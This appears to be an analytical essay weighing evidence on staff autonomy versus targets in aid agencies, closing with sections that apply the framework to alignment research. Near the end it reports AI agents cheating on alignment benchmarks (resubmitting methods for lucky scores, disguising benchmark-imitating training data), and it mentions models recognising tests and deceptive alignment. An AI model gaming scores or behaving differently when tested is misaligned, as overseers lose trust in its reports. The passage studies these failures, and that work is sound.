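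This supports Honig's claim about predictability and strengthens the tentative evidence in his earlier data that field offices help only when their staff have some freedom to act. In the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of the World Bank's Global Footprint*, nearly three times as many team leaders in the field as at headquarters said their location helped them build trust with clients. They may well be right, but Honig's result suggests trust alone does little for a project.

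The design has its own limits. The Bank decides where its senior staff live, and it may post them to fragile states where it already expects progress or is about to make a special effort. The Bank also produces the ratings itself.

Outside scrutiny can influence staff without giving them a target. An access-to-information policy lets citizens ask an agency for documents about its projects. In *When does transparency improve institutional performance?*, Honig, Lall and Parks studied what happened after donors adopted such policies. The study covered more than 20,000 projects from 12 donor agencies in 183 countries between 1956 and 2016, according to *Testing transparency's benefits*, an account by AidData, Parks's research group. Projects did better after an agency adopted a policy only if people could appeal refused requests to an independent body, probably because staff could otherwise refuse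 the requests that would embarrass them.

The study doesn't compare judgment with measurement, so it can't confirm or refute Honig's prediction, but it bears on what might accompany judgment. Honig, Lall and Parks found that appeals helped most where other oversight of projects was weak and where local people could organise more easily. This suggests some staff on weakly supervised projects had been doing less than they could. Appeals also offer a way to catch them without requiring headquarters to choose an indicator, because people who live near a clinic already know what is wrong with it.

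A Ugandan study raises doubts about one benefit of discretion, that it motivates officials to work harder. The political scientist Maria Nagawa surveyed 559 mid-level officials in six ministries, nearly 70 percent of whom had worked on aid projects. Her survey included a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between imaginary projects with randomly varied features, to show which features influence their choices. *Foreign Aid and the Performance of Bureaucrats*, published by CDDRL, a Stanford University research centre, reports that officials strongly preferred projects that gave them discretion and a sense of ownership, but that neither made them more willing to work harder, whereas money did.

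Respondents were answering about imaginary projects and may not know what would motivate them. Discretion could also improve work without increasing effort, if staff used the same hours better. But the result counts against the idea that discretion motivates people, which Honig's account partly relies on. Terry (2026), in *Foreign Aid and the Performance of Bureaucrats*, a brief prepared with Nagawa, reports Nagawa's other finding, that officials on aid projects put more effort into the donors' tasks and less into their ministries' core work. This is consistent with Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, and it means that a donor that looked only at its own project would see an improvement.

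### Freeing officials from approvals

The clearest experiment on authority took place in Punjab, Pakistan, where procurement officers buy ordinary supplies such as paper and printer toner for public offices. A separate government accounting office must approve each purchase before paying. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, 2020) randomly divided 600 of these officers, in 26 districts, into four groups. One group got more autonomy, including cash to spend on small purchases without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents the accounting office could demand. Another could earn bonuses for good value. A third group got both, and the fourth carried on as before.

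Bandiera and colleagues found that autonomy alone reduced prices by 9 percent with no loss of quality, while bonuses did little on average. Both results depended on the accounting offices that acted as monitors, some of which held up approvals until the end of the financial year. Autonomy saved more money where the office tended to delay approvals, and bonuses worked only where it didn't.

An officer who can't get a purchase approved for months has little influence over the price, because suppliers will charge extra for the wait, and a bonus doesn't change that. If approvals come promptly, the officer has more control over the price, and a bonus gives them a reason to bargain.

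This purchasing was about as easy to verify as public work gets, since anyone who knows the going rate for a ream of paper can tell whether an officer overpaid. Freedom still helped more than rewards did, contrary to a simple reading of Honig's theory, on which targets and rewards should suit such work and freedom should add little. Freedom helped by removing a monitor who was making things worse, rather than by letting officers use soft information that their superiors lacked.

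Honig's contrast between headquarters and the field tends to leave out such monitors. He allows for controllers who are ignorant or frightened of legislators, but controllers may also be slow, or may profit from obstructing the work. The harm they do does not depend on how predictable the country is or how hard the work is to check. In *Autonomy*, an article on VoxDev, a site where economists summarise their research, the Pakistan team concluded that checks before a purchase were probably doing more harm than good in many places, and suggested combining autonomy with rigorous audits afterwards. The data from Ghana had suggested something similar.

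Judgment matters more directly in pollution control. The environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat can't inspect every factory often, so somebody has to choose which ones to inspect. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to double the rate of inspection at some plants, assigning the extra visits at random. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, gives the sample as 960 plants in a publication of the same title.

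In the 2014 working paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that plants in the programme were more than twice as likely to be inspected and to be cited for breaking the standards, but that compliance rose only slightly. A regulator that measured itself by inspections and citations would have considered the change a success.

Duflo and colleagues suspected that the random visits were going to the wrong plants, and built a statistical model of how the regulator and the plants respond to each other. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half got less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. They estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times more than the same number of random ones.

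This is good evidence that officials know things about plants that random selection would ignore. Emissions can be measured on the day of a visit but are hard to track between visits, so inspection falls somewhere in the middle of Honig's scale of verifiability, and the result fits his expectations. But the comparison was with a lottery, which uses no information, so it doesn't show that judgment beats formulas. A formula that sent inspectors to the plants with the worst past readings might have done as well as the regulator, or better.

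The pollution reduction figure also comes from simulations with the model, and only partly from the experiment. The discretion belonged to the regulator as an organisation, so the study doesn't show whether individual inspectors should have had more discretion.

Duflo and colleagues added that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. In this setting, more measurement would make discretion more valuable, because officials would know which plants to visit.

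### Attendance, learning and cheques

The best-known evidence in favour of monitoring comes from small rural schools near Udaipur, in the Indian state of Rajasthan. A charity ran the schools, and each had only one teacher, so the children had no lessons when the teacher was absent. *Monitoring Works* (Duflo and Hanna, 2005) reported that teachers in ordinary schools were absent 42 percent of the time.

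The charity gave teachers in half the schools a camera with a tamper-proof date and time stamp, and a pupil photographed the teacher at the start and end of each day. Based on the photographs, the charity paid these teachers 500 rupees for up to ten days' work in a month and 50 rupees for each additional day. Teachers in the other schools got a flat 1,000 rupees a month. Under the new scheme, a teacher who worked 25 days earned 1,250 rupees, and one who worked 12 days earned 600.

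Teacher absence fell to 22 percent. IPA's *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural India*, a summary from a research charity, reports that pupils got about 30 percent more days of instruction. After a year, their test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher than those in the comparison schools, a modest gain.

Cameras and pay changed together, so teachers could have been responding to the monitoring or to the money. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan 2011) used a feature of the pay scheme to separate the two. Late in a month, a teacher who had worked only a few days could no longer reach the ten-day threshold, so another day would earn nothing. Such teachers tended to stay away until the new month began, even though the camera was still there, so money evidently drove most of the improvement.

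Attendance is easy to verify, but learning is hard to verify quickly enough to base a teacher's monthly pay on it. Duflo and Hanna found during unannounced visits that, when the school was open, teachers paid for attendance were as likely to be teaching as those in the comparison group. Holmstrom and Milgrom would have worried that teachers paid to turn up would do nothing else.

So a target can help even where the purpose of the work is hard to check, if it covers something the rest of the work can't be done without. The experiment is consistent with Honig's prediction, because the camera measured only attendance, which is easy to measure, and left the lessons to the teacher. But it weakens any argument that schools shouldn't use targets because learning is hard to measure. The finding applies mainly where many staff are absent, since paying for attendance can't do much where the teacher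 already comes every day and teaches badly.

Abhijit Banerjee, Duflo and Rachel Glennerster tried something similar with government nurses in the same district. The charity recorded whether nurses were at their posts, and the government health administration was to cut the pay of those absent too often. At first many more nurses turned up. Then supervisors excused more and more absences, and within about a year and a half the scheme had stopped working. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* concludes that people inside the system will quickly undermine incentives if supervisors have any discretion in applying them.

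That is one of the clearest examples of staff using discretion against the purpose of a programme, and Honig's rival could fairly cite it. However, the discretion belonged to supervisors for whom attendance was a low priority, not to people trying to serve patients in a changing situation. The schools had avoided the problem because pay depended on the photographs and the charity wanted the scheme to succeed.

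The nurses' case also shows that people can meet a target without achieving much. While the incentive was raising nurses' attendance, it brought in no more patients. At any given time researchers found fewer than one patient at a health centre, down from two or three a couple of years earlier. Attendance was a nearly useless indicator in the clinic, though it had been useful in the school, where children were already waiting for the teacher. Villagers who had long since given up on the public nurse had gone elsewhere, and they didn't return when she came to work more often.

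Monitoring worked with much lighter pressure in the southern state of Telangana. In 2018 the state began giving farmers money to invest in their crops, and local officials had to hand out the cheques. J-PAL's *Using Cell Phones to Monitor the Delivery of Government Payments to Farmers* explains that such staff are hard to monitor because they work across thousands of often remote communities, and officials at every level may misreport how they are doing. The farmers were therefore the obvious people to ask about delivery.

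Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring*, had officials in randomly chosen areas told that their performance would be measured by calling farmers. The programme distributed nearly a billion dollars to 5.7 million people. In those areas, the number of farmers who never got their money fell by 7.8 percent. Since most farmers got theirs anyway, this meant roughly one more cheque delivered for every 80 farmers. But the calls were cheap, at 3.6 cents for each extra dollar delivered, according to the World Bank's documentation of the data (2025).

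This case resembles Honig's example of the Turkish road. Everyone knew beforehand what officials should do, and a farmer could say with certainty whether the cheque had come. Getting cheques to farmers was the whole purpose of the task, so nobody had to rely on a proxy such as the number of distribution meetings held. Measurement worked well here, as Honig would expect.

### Why the experiments look kinder to monitoring

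In the West African surveys, incentives and monitoring were associated with fewer completed projects, but in the experiments on teachers and farmers' payments, monitoring helped. Experiments are usually the better guide to cause and effect, and the survey results may partly reflect managers in Nigeria and Ghana monitoring most where things are already going badly. The surveys and experiments also examined different things.

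A camera in a one-teacher school measures a single action that nearly everyone agrees is necessary, while the ministries' scores describe a general style of management applied to people with many duties. Rasul and colleagues pointed out that mid-level officials may handle more tasks than teachers or nurses, and that their effort is less certainly connected to anything observable. Under those conditions, rewarding one task harms others.

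The nurses' scheme would have looked like a success if the researchers had stopped after six months. People need time to learn how to game a scheme, and supervisors need time to learn which exemptions nobody will question. Rasul and colleagues' finding about long-serving officials suggests that the harm from monitoring may build up over years, after most experiments have ended.

Experiments also concentrate on work with easily measured results, as Honig's figures on aid evaluations suggested. Even if monitoring kept succeeding in them, that would not show that targets suit work whose results are harder to measure.

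### Which dimension has better support

The table places the main studies on Honig's two dimensions. "Predictable" describes the task as well as the country, because buying paper can be routine even in a country with unpredictable politics.

| Work | Type of evidence | Easy to check? | Predictable? | Honig's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian public projects | Observational | Mostly | No | Fits on freedom, not on monitoring |
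| Ghanaian civil service tasks | Observational | Varies | Varies | Fits on clarity beforehand, not on clarity afterwards |
| World Bank projects | Observational | Varies | Varies | Fits |
| Transparency in aid | Observational | Varies | Varies | Not a test |
| Procurement in Pakistan | Experiment | Yes | Mostly | Partly contradicts |
| Pollution inspections in Gujarat | Experiment and model | Partly | Partly | Fits |
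| Teachers' attendance | Experiment | Yes, but learning is not | Yes | Fits |
| Nurses' attendance | Experiment | Yes, but health is not | Yes | Fits at first, then supervisors undermined it |
| Payments in Telangana | Experiment | Yes | Yes | Fits |

The evidence is stronger for verifiability as a guide to where targets are safe. Measurement worked when it captured the purpose of a task, as in Telangana, or something essential to that purpose, as in the schools. It achieved little when the count was easy to raise and only loosely related to the goal, as with the nurses and the random inspections. These experimental results agree with what Honig saw in the South African towns.

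The evidence is much less clear on whether freedom becomes *more* valuable as work gets harder to check. Pakistan's officers did better with freedom on work that was easy to check, and Ghana's officials seemed to benefit most from it where someone could assess the result. Honig's own pooled estimate for administrative projects also showed no extra benefit. A manager who can't check results has good reason to distrust targets, but that isn't yet evidence that staff will do well without them.

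Predictability has better support as a guide to where freedom helps. The World Bank results and the finding about tasks that are hard to define in advance both agree with Honig's main regressions. All of this evidence is observational, though, and he produced most of it himself. None of the experiments compared the same management change in a stable place and an unstable one. The Pakistani experiment came closest by comparing monitors who delayed with monitors who did not, but its result concerned the quality of the supervisor, which is neither of Honig's axes.

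### From single tasks to whole organisations

Honig's theory concerns how an agency runs, including whom it attracts, what its people choose to learn and how they treat one another. An experiment that changes one rule for one job holds nearly all of this constant. The Rajasthan teachers, for example, already had their jobs when the cameras were introduced. If a school system tied teachers' pay to photographs for 20 years, it might recruit people who are punctual but indifferent to children, or drive out those who resent the camera. A trial lasting a year or two would miss most of these effects.

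Improving performance on one task can also worsen performance on others that the researchers didn't measure. With Nagawa's Ugandan officials, each donor's project could look better while the ministry as a whole got weaker. Researchers would have to follow everything the staff do to detect this, and few experiments attempt that.

Pakistan's 9 percent could be too low or too high as a forecast for a permanent reform. The study gave a few hundred officers freedom only for its duration, and people who expect the rules to return have little reason to put effort into learning. Freedom they can count on may therefore do more good. But the officers may also have behaved unusually well because researchers were watching, which would make the figure too high.

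*Can training improve organizational culture?* (2020) shows that experiments can be run on the scale of a whole civil service. For a year, researchers added a module on innovation to the standard training of Ghana's mid-level officials and chose who received it by lottery. Culture and performance were both better 6 to 18 months later. But individual training is much easier to randomise than authority. To test Honig's theory the same way, a government would have to exempt a random half of its ministries from central targets for years and find a measure of success that did not become a target.

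## What happened when aid agencies tried to trust their staff more

In July 2014 DFID replaced its programme rules in every office at once, hoping that staff would use their judgment more. Because no offices kept the old rules for comparison, the reform is weaker evidence than the experiments, or even the project ratings. But it shows what can hinder an agency that wants to trust its staff.

### DFID's Smart Rules

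DFID called the new framework the Smart Rules. The Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), a watchdog that reports to Parliament rather than ministers, examined it within months. According to ICAI's *Rapid Review of DFID's Smart Rules* (2014), the old system had 200 compliance steps, and staff drafting the case for a new programme reportedly had to consult 120 documents. DFID reduced the steps to 37 rules in a 105-page document, in which it told staff to adapt programmes to local realities and take well-managed risks. In later revisions, it stopped requiring ministers to approve full programme documents and raised the amount that officials could approve themselves.

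ICAI welcomed the simpler procedures and the idea of trusting front-line staff, and country offices told it they liked the new flexibility. But the rules were very new and its reviewers worked mainly from documents and interviews, so the review is better evidence of what the rules allowed than of what staff did with them.

ICAI also noticed ways that control could return. The document contained many instructions with the word "must" that were not among the 37 rules, and ICAI warned against "rules by stealth". Staff reported that some senior managers had declared a "zero risk appetite". ICAI's own advice shows how reasonable requests can lengthen a rulebook. It wanted leaner rules, but it also wanted minimum standards for consulting the people a project serves, and more guidance on managing risk, starting projects on time and handing them over at the end.

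Some DFID staff had told ICAI that managers pressed them to inflate project scores. This matters for Honig's finding that DFID's ratings hardly fell in fragile countries, although ICAI did not report that the pressure was greater in those countries, and the scores may not be the ones Honig used. Still, the staff's accounts are a reason to doubt that a secure budget was enough to make DFID candid.

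### One officer with two jobs

Thirty of the 37 rules mentioned the Senior Responsible Owner (SRO), the official who answers for a programme. ICAI liked the role but warned that it would not work if SROs became "the focus of potential blame for failure". Honig believes this happened. He counted the phrase "SRO must" 64 times in the October 2019 edition of the rules. An SRO had to update financial forecasts every month, make sure someone physically checked the programme's assets every year, and see that the programme followed the guidance on displaying the British aid logo. The SRO was often the person DFID expected to use judgment, or that person's boss.

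Honig concluded that staff were using their judgment only modestly more than before, if at all. SROs believed, rightly or wrongly, that they would suffer if they did anything they couldn't formally justify and something then went wrong.

Honig's account rests on informal conversations with between 20 and 50 people over several years, which he acknowledged were not a systematic sample. People who choose to discuss such rules with a well-known critic of central control may not be typical. His count of "SRO must" also measures only what the document required. He gave no similar count for the old rules, so the burden on staff may have fallen a good deal. DFID already ranked second of 33 donors on his autonomy scale, so a reform that changed little there might change more at an agency where staff have less freedom.

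His explanation is still plausible, because officers who expect to be punished for using their judgment are unlikely to use it, even with permission. A department head at a government aid agency that Honig did not name told him he had asked his staff to draft a directive telling field offices to use their judgment more. Honig thought this was no more likely to work than a directive to get better results. He would have preferred the manager to find out why staff weren't already using their judgment, which might be because of promotion standards or procurement rules. He heard complaints about both at Sida, Sweden's aid agency, whose formal policies give staff unusual freedom.

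Honig also wished that DFID had tried the Smart Rules in a few places first, perhaps with ethnographers in the offices to watch how staff responded. We would then know much more about whether the SRO role was the problem.

### Giving an account and doing the accounts

When Honig presented his book at aid agencies, the most common question was what would happen to accountability. The people asking had good reason to worry. Legislators can check whether a project held the 50 courses it promised, but if the agency reports only that its adviser made sensible decisions, a lazy or corrupt adviser can file much the same report as a good one. Rules also protect honest staff, who can tell a minister asking for a favour that the rules forbid it.

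In *The Limits of Accounting-Based Accountability in Education (and Far Beyond)*, Honig and Pritchett (2019) replied that this objection confuses accountability with accounting. In their view, people owe an explanation to those who can judge their work, and numbers are only part of it, though in some jobs they are nearly all of it. A process server, who delivers legal papers, only has to prove that the papers arrived. A judge has to publish reasons for a verdict, because reporting how many days the trial lasted can't justify it. The table compares some of their examples.

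| Job | What numbers can show | Who judges the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Process server | Whether the papers arrived | Little is left to judge |
| Judge | Attendance, length of trials | Other judges, review boards and the public |
| Army officer | Losses, objectives gained | Superiors, through reports after the action |
| Dentist | Cavities filled | Patients, who can go elsewhere |

Aid workers are harder to judge than anyone else in this table. Other judges can review a judge's decision because they know the law and can read the same evidence, but an adviser in a Sudanese ministry may be the only outsider who knows the people involved. Officials and villagers who dislike a project usually can't switch donors the way patients can switch dentists. Even if an agency requires its adviser to explain every decision, it may have nobody well placed to say whether the explanation is true.

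Honig proposes that colleagues, supervisors and recipients do much of the checking through frequent conversation, and that agencies sometimes replace counts of outputs with data on whether recipients use a service and are satisfied with it. These conversations take up the time of people who know the work. Pritchett noted in his review of Honig's book that numerical accounting can be done on a large scale in a way that explanations of the work cannot. He thought this helps explain why dentists, lawyers and architects tend to work in fairly small firms. DFID (2017) had 1,200 live programmes. A minister could read a table of 1,200 results in an afternoon, but 1,200 explanations would need many well-informed readers, whom the minister would also have to trust.

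### Fraud and the price of preventing it

The fear of corruption is harder to answer. Honig's best example comes from a USAID project in Liberia between 2006 and 2008, in which agency staff, contractors and Liberian employees worked and made decisions together. One person on the project solicited bribes from suppliers. Local colleagues heard about it through people they knew and confronted the culprit as a group. One of them recalled the message as "ruining it for us", and the culprit reportedly stopped.

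Headquarters would probably never have discovered such petty fraud. But the method worked because the other employees were honest and proud of the project. The Global Fund's investigators later found systemic fraud among staff of Liberia's health ministry, and people who share the proceeds are unlikely to confront one another.

Honig would keep some controls and penalties for fraud, but he wants agencies to compare the fraud a rule prevents with the useful work it also prevents. If strict rules reduce fraud from 5 percent of a budget to 1 percent but make the honest spending 10 percent less effective, the agency gets about 89 percent of the possible value (0.99 × 0.9), compared with 95 percent without the rules. If fraud without the rules would be 20 percent, the agency would get only 80 percent without them, so the rules would be well worth having. Few agencies know either number, because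 they can count the fraud they catch but not the fraud they miss or the useful work their rules prevent.

### When staff don't care about the mission

Honig (2022), in *Managing for Motivation as Public Performance Improvement Strategy in Education*, conceded that relying less on monitoring makes abuse, fraud and corruption more likely. He also accepted that trust may worsen performance if staff don't care about the agency's goals and managers can't get them to. He called a workforce's potential to care about those goals "motivate-ability". It is high if staff already care, middling if the agency could recruit people who do, and low if no such people are available.

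Honig thinks that most public servants care enough about their work. He cited data from 79 countries showing that professionals, technicians and senior officials earn less in government than they could outside it, and inferred that many of them value the work itself. Job security and pensions may also explain why they accept lower pay.

Honig and Pritchett deliberately began with a hard case, one of the best-known successes of monitoring, in which cameras halved teachers' absence in Rajasthan. They accepted the result but thought the gain in learning was too small to transform a school system. It equaled moving a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 57th, at a time when more than a quarter of Indian fourth-graders couldn't read a single word. A camera can achieve nothing more once every teacher comes every day. Honig and Pritchett predicted that teachers managed this way would lose their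 motivation and eventually do only what someone could observe.

The experiment showed no sign of that, since the monitored teachers were as likely as the others to be teaching when their schools were open. A trial by Iqbal Dhaliwal and Rema Hanna gives Honig and Pritchett better support. In that trial, monitoring improved attendance among Indian health workers, though not among doctors, but the workers became less satisfied with their jobs and vacancies at the health centres became harder to fill.

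Even so, a school whose teacher is absent four days in ten has no accountability of either kind, whether based on explanation or on numbers, and monitoring with a camera at least gets the teacher into the classroom. Honig and Pritchett want governments to build accountability based on explanation first and add numbers later, but they admitted that they had no complete answer to how governments could do this.

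### Different methods for different tasks

Honig proposed that agencies stop holding every team accountable in the same way. A team that delivers vaccines would work to strict targets, while a team that strengthens health systems in fragile states would mostly explain its decisions to people who understand the work. He would keep such teams separate, because reporting routines shape how staff work, and staff find it hard to switch from one routine to another.

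Honig suggested that, for work that requires judgment, managers should start by assuming that staff are honest and competent, and change their minds only if given a reason. Field staff would lead, while headquarters would supply expertise and defend reasonable decisions that turned out badly. He also suggested assessing a whole portfolio of projects rather than each one, so that an official could take a good risk without endangering their career. That might have eased the fear that seems to have spoiled the SRO role.

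These changes would be easier if funders and agencies talked more. A World Bank executive director told Honig that setting targets didn't produce the desired results but was the only way to move the system at all. Honig's impression is that most agencies use only 70 to 90 percent of the freedom their funders mean to give them. Agency staff have sometimes asked him to find out discreetly whether a funder meant to forbid something, and about half the time the funder hadn't. If he is right, some agencies could give their staff more freedom just by asking their funders what is allowed.

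Honig prefers judgment except where a donor can pay for the result it wants. In cash-on-delivery aid, a donor and a recipient government agree on an outcome, such as children completing primary school, and on a price for each unit of progress. An independent body checks how much progress was made. At $100 for each additional child, the government would earn $5 million if 50,000 more children finished school, whether it had built classrooms, trained teachers or provided lunches. It would earn nothing for these efforts if no more children finished.

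Honig strongly supports this approach where the outcome is easy to verify, within the recipient's control and very hard to manipulate. Where those conditions don't hold, he opposes paying for the next-best measure and thinks the donor should reduce monitoring and rely on judgment instead. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports such a sharp switch if the work is worthless without the part that can't be measured. But the Rajasthan teachers are a counterexample. Their attendance is a poor measure of learning, yet paying them for it helped pupils learn. Before rejecting an imperfect measure, a donor should ask whether staff can score well on it without doing anything useful.

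### Managing people so that they care

In these proposals, Honig mostly took the motives of staff as given. In his book *Mission Driven Bureaucrats* (2024), he argued that management changes those motives. He distinguished managing for compliance, which relies on rules and monitoring, from managing for empowerment, in which managers give staff autonomy and help them see the good their work does.

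The idea goes back to Douglas McGregor, who argued in 1960 that employees tend to become what their managers assume they are. People treated as shirkers do the minimum, which convinces their managers that they need watching, while people whose managers trust and support them come to care more about the work. Honig added that management also affects who joins and who leaves.

In slides about the book, Honig (2024) drew on more than 4 million survey responses from civil servants. When staff in an agency reported more supportive management than before, they also tended to report more motivation. When they reported less support, the most motivated were especially likely to say they meant to leave. These findings are consistent with his argument, but a contented employee may rate everything in a survey highly, and many people who say they will leave a job never do.

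Honig's smaller study in Detroit came closer to measuring actual behaviour. He and two colleagues surveyed and interviewed people who had won competitive scholarships to train for child welfare work. Honig reported that the most committed were the most likely to quit when the job didn't let them help children. He also cited a Brazilian study in which greater autonomy reduced teacher turnover by more than 20 percentage points and improved pupils' learning.

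The best evidence that a sense of purpose can work better than bonuses comes from an experiment by Muhammad Yasir Khan with government health workers in Pakistan. Some could earn bonuses for making more home visits. Others got no extra money, but watched a video about the purpose of their work and discussed it once a month for three months. The workers who could earn bonuses made the most visits, but children's health improved more with the other group, who did better health checks and taught parents more about preventing disease.

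This is what Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect of a bonus that covers only part of a job. But Khan's experiment changed how workers thought about their jobs, not how much autonomy they had, so it doesn't show that autonomy creates motivation. Nagawa's survey in Uganda suggests that autonomy may not make people work harder.

Honig sometimes reads other people's research as more favourable to his argument than their results are. He wrote that in Nigeria, Ghana and aid agencies, autonomy helps more when work is harder to monitor. But in Ghana autonomy looked best where someone could assess the result afterwards, and his own pooled estimate for administrative aid projects showed no extra benefit from autonomy.

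In *Colliding visions of government*, a review of the book, Davis (2024) warned that the lessons of one of its most attractive cases might not apply elsewhere. Thai district officials are among the most motivated in a global survey, and they work with village chiefs largely as they see fit. Nobody planned this success. The officials have this freedom because the centralised bureaucracy in Bangkok has little reach into the districts.

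If McGregor was right, loosening control will also take a long time to improve results. Honig expects staff who have spent years under tight control to make less good use of new freedom than people who always had it. This could explain why the Smart Rules changed so little. The delay also makes the theory harder to test, because a reformer can always say that an agency that hasn't improved needs more time.

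### What became of the two agencies

DFID had only six years to make the Smart Rules work before the British government merged it with the Foreign Office in September 2020. In 2021 the government cut aid to 0.5 percent of national income, below the 0.7 percent target set in law. On 1 July 2025 USAID stopped running aid programmes, and the State Department took over those that remained.

Governments merge and close agencies for many reasons, so neither event tests Honig's theory about how to run a project. But both are relevant to his claim that insecure agencies measure to protect themselves. USAID produced numbers for Congress for decades and was still closed. DFID was more politically secure than almost any other donor, but it lost its independence five years after Parliament passed that law. Careful reporting and good use of freedom may each help an agency for a while, but neither guarantees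 its autonomy.

We can't infer from the closures whether the two foreign ministries rely more on targets than the agencies they absorbed. A diplomat may care less about how many people attended a course and more about whether a project pleases the host government, so field staff could lose freedom without getting any new targets. To find out, researchers would need to see who can change a project's plan, how long approval takes and what happens to officials whose decisions turn out badly.

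Staff can also lose autonomy without a merger. Honig cites Janet Vähämäki's history of Sida, which traces the agency's systems for monitoring results back to 1971. Outside pressure for measurable results has repeatedly reduced the freedom of Sida's staff. Each reversal may make the next reform harder, because staff then have good reason to be cautious when managers offer them freedom again.

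## How far the results of alignment research can be checked

People who fund or manage alignment research, like an aid agency's headquarters, have to decide how much to rely on targets. Honig argues that this depends partly on whether an outsider can check the work in time to act on it. That varies within alignment research, as it does within health aid. It is easier to check whether a model has become less flattering to its users than whether researchers have correctly worked out how a system that nobody has built might deceive its developers.

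### From a published method to a safe system

The outputs of alignment research include papers, software tools and scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. An intermediate result is a change in a model's behaviour, such as lying less often across a wide range of tests. The final outcome funders want is for systems far more capable than today's to be safe.

Outputs such as papers are easy to count but only loosely connected to behaviour. A paper can attract attention without leading any developer to train a model differently. *TastyBench*, an early test of whether AI models can pick out good research, used how quickly papers collected citations as a proxy for quality, which its creators soon suspected was flawed. A higher benchmark score is closer to the goal, but the model may have learned to do well on that test and little else.

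The link between behaviour in tests and the final outcome is weaker still. Later models may differ greatly from those researchers test now, and may work alone for days on tasks that no test covers. Models also often identify a situation as a possible test, which makes test scores a weaker measure of how they would otherwise behave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes safety tests of one of the company's leading models, warns that seeing no failures does not prove the model reliable in other settings.

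Timing is a bigger problem in alignment research than in most aid work. A town that gets poor training can get better training later. But nobody can observe whether a far more capable system is safe until it is built, and a bad enough failure might leave no chance to correct it. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) contrasts this with research on making AI more capable, where a team whose training run fails can usually try again. An error in a safety case, the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use, could do much more harm than a failed training run.

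### Sorting the tasks

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they mainly ask whether a clear metric improved, as when a developer trains a model to be more honest on a set of tests. In "normal science", they ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an explanation fits the data, but experiments or mathematics help them settle disagreements. Carlsmith counts a lot of alignment research as normal science, including the discovery that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in other ways. People can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it. Examples include describing how a future system might become dangerous and planning a laboratory's overall approach to safety.

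These categories depend on how the work can be checked, not on how much original thought it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it wouldn't count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, because other physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions.

The table sorts some typical alignment tasks, with the easiest to check at the top.

| Task | What people can check now | What they can't check yet |
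|---|---|---|
| Reducing a known failure, such as flattery | The model's scores, including on hidden tests | Whether it behaves as well in real use |
| Finding out how training changes behaviour | Whether others get the same result | Whether it holds for far more capable models |
| Helping people supervise work they can't judge alone | Whether the method works on questions with known answers | Whether it works when nobody knows the answer |
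| Writing a safety case | Whether each piece of evidence is accurate | Whether the conclusion is right |
| Describing how future systems might cause harm | Whether critics find the argument sound | Whether such systems would do it |

Every row of the table has an entry in the last column, so each alignment task includes something its measure would miss. The Turkish road was different, because passing an inspection was most of what the agency was paying for. Even the most measurable alignment task is more like teacher attendance in Rajasthan, which was worth paying for but didn't show whether children had learned anything.

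Tasks can also move up the table. Deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to avoid correction, began as a theoretical worry. Carlsmith points out that researchers can test such ideas better as models grow more capable. A manager who sorted the tasks a few years ago would need to sort them again.

### Ten failures with scores attached

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents the most measurable kind of alignment work. They chose ten well-known failures, including deception, revealing private information and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), and a small open model for studying each. For each failure, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature and the other agents' results, write up a method, train the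 small model for about half an hour and receive a score.

The score came from three to five benchmarks for the same failure. On each one, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. A model that went from 60 to 70 percent would have closed a quarter of the gap. They then combined the results using a geometric mean, which for two benchmarks is the square root of their product. A method that closed 64 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 4 percent on the other would score 16 percent, while a method that closed 34 percent on both would score 34 percent. The earlier example of a field officer who neglected follow-up used the same formula, but here it helps the manager because both parts of the work count towards the score.

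Each of the ten failures had one further benchmark that the agents never saw. On this hidden test, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model for every failure. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they nearly always reduced misbehaviour in audits designed to provoke it over several turns of conversation. When agents trained against a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, so it seems to take several measures, even imperfect ones, to find methods whose improvements do.

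For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The conditions favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts and therefore probably a little lucky. Chen and colleagues acknowledged both points and did not treat the result as a direct comparison.

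They also started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. When each attempt soon gets a fairly reliable score, trying many things seems to make up for not having an expert's sense of which directions are promising.

In Honig's terms, the agents had a firm target and much freedom in how to reach it, like a government in cash-on-delivery aid. They also had rules, such as bans on using the benchmarks' own data and on copying a stronger model. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, but some built training data to imitate a benchmark and tried to disguise it. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard. That is a good record, but it covers only the cheating that the monitors caught,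 and these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

One early experiment came closer to real development. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The model trained on that data scored 65 percent on audits covering all ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising its results on the same kind of audit, so the comparison may overstate how well it did.

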